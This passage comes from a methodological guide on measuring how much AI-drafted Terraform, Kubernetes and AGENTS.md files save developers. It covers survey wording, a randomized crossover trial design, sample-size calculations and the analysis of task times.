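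Neither method can measure how hard a configuration value was to find. Epoch AI instructed the models to give small time estimates for simple configuration edits, even when the change was large. That is sensible for a list of version numbers, but a model following the same rule would estimate a few minutes for the Kubernetes correction from 400m to 400Mi, which might have taken someone an afternoon.

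### Opinions and measurements across studies

Opinions are also more favourable than measurements across the research as a whole. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a systematic review that found 187 different measures in 45 papers, sorted 167 productivity results by whether they favoured AI. The table divides these results in two ways, by what the researchers measured and by how they reported it.

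| Type of result | Number | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's perceptions | 90 | 71.1% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Objective measures | 77 | 54.5% | 29.9% | 14.3% | 1.3% |
| A tendency that the researchers described | 54 | 81.5% | 5.6% | 13.0% | 0% |
| Shares of respondents | 37 | 56.8% | 29.7% | 0% | 13.5% |
| Statistically tested effects | 76 | 53.9% | 31.6% | 13.2% | 1.3% |

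More than half of the objective results still favour AI, so opinions exaggerate a pattern that other evidence partly supports. The differences between the types are statistically significant, but the reviewers treat the tests as exploratory because several results often came from the same paper. The review also counts only the direction of each result, so savings of 2% and 50% both count as positive.

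Some of the gap may come from the questions. Many surveys ask people whether they agree that AI has improved their productivity, and the answer scale does not show whether those who disagree saw no difference or were slowed down. This may be why none of the 37 results based on shares of respondents was negative.

### What only the developer can report

Self-reports are still the only source of data on some important effects, such as how tired people are after correcting drafts all day. The few papers in the review that covered well-being relied entirely on self-reports.

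Satisfaction is also separate from time saved. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of 2,898 engineers, 86% were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, although about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. Nearly 400 were very satisfied but reported saving only 30 minutes a week, and more than 100 who reported saving over two hours were neutral or dissatisfied. Those engineers' estimates of time saved did not simply reflect how much they liked the tool.

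Logs also cannot show what a developer would have done without the draft. METR got its evidence that some AI-assisted work would not have been done without AI by asking people.

Surveys are inexpensive, and they are becoming more useful as trials get harder to run. When developers began refusing to work without AI, METR listed carefully worded questionnaires and time-use studies among the methods it still considered promising.

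### Questions that help

For a survey about configuration files, the evidence above suggests replacing some common questions:

| Common question | Problem | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| Do you agree that AI makes you more productive? | "Disagree" can mean no change or slower | Were you faster, slower or about the same, and by how many minutes? |
| How much time does AI save you? | Asks for a general impression | How many minutes did you spend on this file, including prompting, reading and correcting? |
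| How much faster do you work with AI? | Includes jobs that were not worth doing by hand | How long would work of the same value have taken without AI? |
| How long would this file have taken to write by hand? | Assumes that the developer would have written it from scratch | Without AI, would you have written this file, adapted an old one or done without it? |

The second replacement, asking developers to record their hours soon after each task, has the best support, because developers in METR's trial did this accurately but misjudged the overall saving. The records cover only the time with AI, so researchers still need a comparison with work done by hand. In METR's survey, developers gave lower answers when asked about value than when asked about speed, but nobody knows whether the lower answers were closer to the truth. METR knows of only one study that both surveyed and timed the same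 developers on the same measure, its own early-2025 trial.

The timing of survey questions may matter as much as their wording. *AI Tools in Software Development* (2026) proposes experience sampling, in which researchers ask people at intervals during their work what they are doing. A developer can then report waiting for the agent as it happens instead of recalling it days later. The paper also recommends combining these answers with telemetry, which could show whether the configuration file was open at the time.

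METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity about company-wide gains, because they may give less biased answers than staff. But a manager is unlikely to know how long an engineer spent correcting one access policy, so the engineer is the better source for a single file.

The number of respondents matters too. METR (2026) judged that a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the level of detail and framing of its questions.

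METR also wants to question its respondents again to compare the gains they forecast with the gains they later report. Even if the two match, both could be wrong, as they were when developers in METR's early-2025 trial gave similar figures before and after the work.

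## A worked design for a trial of AI-drafted configuration files

This trial would suit a company whose developers regularly write Terraform and Kubernetes files. Over about eight weeks, 43 developers would each do 12 configuration tasks from their normal work, with each task randomly assigned to be done with or without an AI draft. That should be enough to detect a time saving of 20%. Numbers without a named source are assumptions, which a company should replace with figures from its own records.

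### Three ways to produce a file

- **Old file.** The developer copies the closest existing file and adapts it. Web searches are allowed, but chatbots and AI autocomplete are not, which is the rule Becker and colleagues used.
- **AI draft.** The developer writes a prompt, an agent drafts the file, and the developer corrects it.
- **Checked draft.** The same agent drafts the file, but a script then runs `terraform validate`, `terraform plan` and a security scanner, or a schema check and a scanner for Kubernetes. The agent gets up to three attempts to fix the errors before the developer sees the file.

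Developers in the comparison condition start from an old file because few developers write one from scratch. They may copy only files that existed before the trial, since otherwise someone could adapt an AI draft from an earlier task in a task meant to be done without AI. The trial has two AI conditions so that it can measure separately what the draft saves and what the checks add. This requires that the agent in the AI draft condition has no access to the checking tools and that the company uses the same model version throughout.

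In METR's early-2025 trial, developers could choose whether to use AI, and they used none in 16.4% of the labelled recordings where it was allowed. That choice suited a study of access to AI, but in this trial every task in the AI conditions starts with a draft. The developer may discard the draft and write the file by hand, but the time already spent still counts.

### Task, developer or team

Chance could assign single tasks, whole developers or whole teams to a condition.

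| What chance assigns | What it protects against | What can still go wrong | Developers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Differences in skill between people | Developers withhold tasks, or carry habits from one condition to another | 38 |
| Developers | Withholding of single tasks, and habits carried over | Developers refuse to take part | About 120 |
| Teams | Colleagues passing AI drafts to people who should work without them | One reorganisation or product launch can distort a condition | About 250 |

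The numbers in the last column follow from the sample-size calculation below. They rise because tasks by the same person tend to be alike, so 12 tasks from one developer say less about a condition than 12 from different people. If each developer works in only one condition, the required number of tasks grows by this factor:

**1 + (tasks per developer − 1) × correlation between one developer's tasks**

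With 12 tasks and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 3.2. The figure for teams assumes six developers per team and a correlation of 0.05 between tasks done by different members.

Assigning tasks, rather than developers, to the three conditions is the best choice for most companies because few have 120 developers who write configuration files. Every developer then works in all three conditions, which researchers call a crossover design. The drawback is that people learn during the trial, get tired of it, or carry a trick from one condition into the next, and any of these can threaten the validity of the results. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024) reviewed 67 such experiments and found that researchers had dealt properly with only 29.5% of these threats. All the papers reviewed had cited guidelines on how to deal with them, so the usual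 practice is probably worse.

Medical trials often leave a gap between treatments so that the first wears off, but developers can't unlearn a technique. The trial therefore handles the problem in three other ways:

1. Everyone practises with the agent before the first task. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Google also trained both groups before assigning them.
2. Each developer's 12 tasks form four blocks of three. Every block contains each condition once, in random order, so learning affects all three about equally.
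3. The analysis includes the position of each task and the condition of the one before it.

### Keeping tasks in the trial

In this design, a coordinator enters every configuration request that reaches the team, because METR's late-2025 trial let developers choose which tasks to submit, and the tasks they withheld distorted it. The developer forecasts how long each request would take with and without AI, and sees whether AI is allowed only when opening the task to start work. This prevents developers from saving the tasks without AI for a quiet day. Becker and colleagues could not rule that out in their trial, because developers chose the order of their tasks after seeing the assignments.

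Developers may also be more willing to take part than METR's were. They would do only a third of these tasks without AI, instead of half, and only for eight weeks. METR is considering shorter trials for the same reason. It is also considering set tasks, but these would make the result depend on a few tasks the researchers picked.

Developers who still object to a particular task may veto it before they see its condition, and the coordinator records the veto with the two forecasts. If developers veto 60 of 576 requests and expect AI to halve the time on those but save only 25% on the rest, the trial probably understates the saving. Such forecasts are useful even when they are too optimistic. In METR's early-2025 trial, the slowdown shrank as the predicted saving grew, and there was no slowdown on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least a third.

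### Abandoned tasks

Leaving out unfinished tasks would bias the result if people gave up more often in one condition. How to treat a task depends on why it stopped:

- **The request is withdrawn.** The task leaves the trial, whatever its condition. Someone who does not know the condition makes that decision.
- **The developer gives up.** A colleague finishes the file in the same condition, and the researchers add the two times together.
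- **The developer never opens the task.** After two weeks it passes to a colleague, again in the same condition.
- **The work exceeds four hours.** The clock stops, and the analysis treats the time as "at least four hours".

Developers in METR's early-2025 trial deliberately dropped 24 tasks. Of these, 11 had turned out too hard, five no longer mattered, and someone else had done three. Under the rules above, the 11 hard tasks would have stayed in the trial.

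Some time records will still be missing, and the researchers should test how much that matters. Becker and colleagues had no review time for 27 tasks. They assumed an hour of review for the tasks done with AI and none for the others, then reversed the assumption. The estimated slowdown was 14% in one case and 23% in the other, so the missing data could not have changed the conclusion.

### Recording minutes when agents run in parallel

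Every task gets its own workspace, a separate copy of the project, because parallel agents make time per task harder to measure, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes. Google's trial timed work by workspace and added time spent in related tools such as code search. No minute is counted twice, as with Meta's diff authoring time.

The main measure is active time, meaning the minutes a developer spends prompting, reading, editing or waiting for the agent. Time spent on another task while the agent works does not count. The researchers also report the elapsed time from opening the task to acceptance. They report the delay between each switch to other work and the first edit there as a rough measure of the time lost to interruption.

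In activity logs, a developer who is reading can look like one who is away, so the company should also record the screen for about one task in five, with the developer's consent. It should expect many of these recordings to be unusable. Becker and colleagues labelled 128 but could use only 74 after removing those that were broken, showed AI use where it was not allowed, or differed from the reported time by more than 20%.

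### Four outcomes, in order

A trial that uses a dozen of the 187 measures in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* could easily find one that favours AI by chance. The researchers should therefore publish a ranking of the outcomes before the first task and judge the trial by the top-ranked outcome. ACM SIGSOFT's *The General Standard*, a set of checklists for software engineering research, warns against reporting only the tests that gave significant results and lists advance registration as desirable.

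**1. Authoring time** is the number of minutes until the file meets a fixed quality standard. The file must pass validation, produce a plan that changes only what the request covers, and pass an acceptance test that the requester wrote beforehand. For the earlier firewall rule, the test would confirm that only addresses in `10.0.4.0/24` can reach port 5432. The agent has no access to this test, because a draft already corrected against it would pass automatically.

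If every file must meet a fixed standard, the researchers don't have to adjust for accuracy afterwards. Bono and colleagues made that adjustment because they thought control participants might give up early. The standard also makes the trial safer than ordinary work, where some faulty files would go live. The researchers should save each first submission and report how many failed.

**2. Minutes spent correcting.** This is the active time from opening the draft or copied file until it passes. It shows where a saving comes from. If checked drafts need less correction but take just as long overall, prompting or waiting must be taking up the time saved.

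**3. Errors found by blind review.** An experienced colleague looks for errors that the bar missed, without knowing how the developer produced the file. A program first removes comments and commit messages and standardises the layout, because these can reveal an AI draft. A second reviewer checks one file in five. The researchers also plant known faults, such as a memory request of 400m, in 20 extra files. If reviewers find 12 of the 20, they are probably missing about 40% of real errors of that kind.

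**4. Rework within 90 days.** A reviewer who does not know which trial condition the file was in reads every later change to it and separates repairs from routine updates. Developers log the minutes each repair takes. A 30-day limit would miss many faults that appear only under heavy load, but one longer than 90 days would delay the result.

Rework is important, but it comes last because it is rare. Detecting a drop from 10% to 5% in the share of files that need repair would take about 430 tasks per condition, nearly three times as many as this trial has.

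### How many tasks

*The General Standard* requires experimenters to justify their sample size, for example with a power analysis, which calculates how many tasks a trial needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size.

The calculation uses the logarithm of time, for two reasons. Completion times are lopsided, with many short tasks and a few very long ones, and logarithms make them more even. They also turn a percentage saving into a fixed difference. A 20% saving is ln 0.8 = −0.223 whether the task takes ten minutes or two hours. The number of tasks is:

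**n per condition = 2 × σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ δ²**

Here δ is the difference to detect, −0.223, and σ is the standard deviation of log time. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a real saving of that size.

Suppose σ is 0.8. If a typical file takes 30 minutes, about two thirds of files would then take between 13 and 67 minutes. The formula gives:

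**2 × 0.64 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0498 ≈ 200 tasks per condition**

If comparing each developer with themselves lowers σ to 0.5, the answer is about 80.

Two earlier trials suggest what σ to expect. It was 0.69 in Google's trial, where everyone did the same task. At that value a trial needs about 150 people per group, and Google had 48, which helps explain its wide interval. Becker and colleagues' published interval implies a σ of about 0.6 for real tasks, after adjusting for developers' forecasts. They also found that accounting for who did a task added very little once the forecast was included. A σ of 0.5 therefore looks optimistic, and 0.6 is safer for planning.

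A trial with three conditions needs more tasks than a trial with two because it has a third group to fill and three comparisons to make instead of one. The extra comparisons raise the risk of at least one false finding from 5% to as much as 14%. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% by three, which replaces 1.96 in the formula with 2.39.

| σ | Two conditions: per condition | Total | Three conditions: per condition | Total |
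|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 202 | 404 | 270 | 810 |
| 0.6 | 114 | 228 | 152 | 456 |
| 0.5 | 79 | 158 | 106 | 318 |

The trial needs 456 tasks, or 38 developers doing 12 tasks each. Allowing for the loss of one task in ten raises that to 43 developers and 516 tasks.

The trial will probably not settle whether the checks save time. If tasks with checked drafts take 10% less time than tasks with unchecked ones, δ shrinks to −0.105 and the trial needs about 680 tasks per condition. The trial is more likely to detect a difference in correction minutes. If correcting takes a third of the total time and the checks affect nothing else, a 10% saving overall is a 30% cut in correction time.

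At a smaller company, 15 developers would complete 60 tasks per condition, enough to detect a saving of about 30%. The trial's acceptance tests and reviews alone take about 225 hours, at ten minutes per test and 15 per review. A 20% saving on a 30-minute file is six minutes, so a company that writes 1,000 files a year would save 100 hours. Such a company would do better to share a trial with others.

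### Analysing the times

The main analysis compares tasks by the condition that chance assigned, even if the developer ignored the draft:

**log(minutes) = a + b₁ × AI draft + b₂ × checked draft + c × log(forecast) + d × position + e × previous condition**

Each developer has their own value of a. "AI draft" and "checked draft" are 1 for tasks in that condition and 0 otherwise, so b₁ and b₂ are the differences between those conditions and adapting an old file. A b₁ of −0.223 would mean a 20% saving. The forecast is the developer's estimate of how long the task would take without AI.

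An average of logarithms gives little weight to the rare file that takes far longer than the rest. Suppose ten files take 30 minutes each by hand. With AI drafts, nine take 20 minutes and one takes four hours. The average log time falls by 0.157, which the company would report as a saving of about 15%, but the total rises from 300 minutes to 420. Becker and colleagues point out that converting their logarithmic result into a change in average time is valid only if the unexplained variation is the same with and without AI. AI drafts that are mostly right and occasionally very wrong would break that condition. The company should also report total minutes per condition, with a confidence interval, and use that figure for its budget.

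### A second stage for agent instruction files

For an AGENTS.md file, minutes to acceptance are not enough. The second stage therefore records how long people spend on each version and then gives an agent the same tasks with each. It uses 20 projects and four versions of the file:

- no file
- an AI draft as written
- an AI draft that a developer has corrected
- an AI draft in which a script has flagged missing paths and commands, which a developer has then corrected

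Two different developers correct the two drafts in each project, since one person would do the second faster. Chance decides who gets which.

The agent then attempts ten tasks per project, taken from changes that developers merged after the files were finished, so that nobody could have written the answers into them. It attempts each task five times with each version, for a total of 4,000 runs. At roughly $1.30 a run, the cost of Sonnet 4.5 in the ETH Zurich study, the total is about $5,200.

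Repetition matters because an agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. ACM SIGSOFT requires enough repetitions in a benchmark to assess how stable the results are. But extra runs of the same task reduce only one kind of uncertainty:

**variance of the difference = v₁ ÷ T + 2 × v₂ ÷ (T × R)**

T is the number of tasks and R the number of runs per task. The effect of the file varies between tasks by v₁, and repeated runs of one task vary by v₂. With invented values of 0.0625 and 0.12, the smallest difference in success rate that the stage could reliably detect is:

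| Tasks | Runs per task and version | Total runs | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 800 | 10.9 points |
| 200 | 5 | 4,000 | 6.6 points |
| 200 | 20 | 16,000 | 5.4 points |
| 400 | 5 | 8,000 | 4.7 points |

Beyond about five runs, money is better spent on more tasks than on more runs. The formula also leaves out differences in files between projects, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

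Developers then bring a random sample of the agent's results up to the project's standard, without knowing which version of the file the agent had. Their times show what a failed run costs. Suppose correcting a draft takes 40 minutes, the agent succeeds 4 percentage points more often with the corrected file, and a failed run costs 15 minutes to put right:

**minutes saved per task = 0.04 × 15 = 0.6**

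**tasks needed to repay the correction = 40 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 67**

With 200 tasks and five runs, the 95% interval around those 4 points would run from about −0.6 to 8.6. The correction would break even after 31 tasks at the top of that range and never at the bottom.

After 90 days, the researchers rerun the tasks with the current version of each file and add the minutes people have spent maintaining it. A file that helped in the first week may by then contain a test command that no longer works.
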